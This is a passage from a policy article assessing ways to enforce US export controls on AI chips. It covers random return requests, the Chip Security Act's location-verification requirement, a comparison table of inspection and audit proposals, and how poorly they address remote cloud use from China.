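Under a cruder method that needs no new software, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require each owner to send that chip to the nearest American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate such return requests as highly effective and argue that they would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. BIS could lend the owner a spare while it examined the original.

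That estimate may be too optimistic for newer systems, in which several chips share one liquid-cooled board and removing one takes the whole board out of service. Two days is also long enough to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore, although for every request the smuggler would still have to find the chip, get it through customs and hand it to an established courier in the right country. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few high-risk places, naming Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

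### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require the commerce secretary to ensure that exported AI chips have a way to verify their location, using whatever techniques are "feasible and appropriate" when the law is enacted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also have required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This reporting duty would cost little and help even before the location technology is ready, but it covers only what exporters learn, and some might choose not to investigate.

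The bill would not require a particular method, which protects it from becoming obsolete but leaves much to the commerce secretary's discretion. Voluntary software on the server and a lock inside the chip might both count as location verification, but they differ greatly in how well they would work and how many objections they raise.

The table compares the main proposals. The ratings in the second column are Avellar and Grunewald's where they gave one.

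| Proposal | Would it detect servers sent on to China? | Would it detect remote use from China? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low effectiveness; papers can be forged | No | Records are spread over many companies and countries |
| Serial-number inspections on site | High, if inspectors test that the servers work | No | Too few inspectors; needs the host country's consent |
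| Video inspections | Medium | No | Open to staging and AI-generated video |
| Random return requests | High | No | Disruption, secure storage at embassies |
| Location checks by signal delay | High once chips are installed, poor in transit | No | Security fears, owners who switch the check off |
| Duty to report diversion | Only what the exporter learns | Only if the duty covers it | Rewards exporters who do not look |
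| Audits of cloud providers' customers | No | Medium | Intrudes on customers' privacy |

Most of the proposals are aimed at chips that are physically moved. A chip in Johor that a company in Shanghai rents would pass the inspection, the embassy check and the landmark-based location test. Only audits of cloud providers, which compare the computing power they sell with the customers who use it, are directly relevant to the November 2026 rule. These audits are also the most sensitive, because a customer list and a record of workloads can reveal what a company is developing. An auditor could limit the intrusion by examining who the customers are and how many chips each one uses, without looking at what they run. This would be enough to apply the rule's threshold, but not to check whether a customer who claims its exemption for recommender systems qualifies.

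None of these methods would have revealed the flight software that G42 allegedly passed to Huawei, and none would detect an engineer explaining to a former partner how to run a large cluster.
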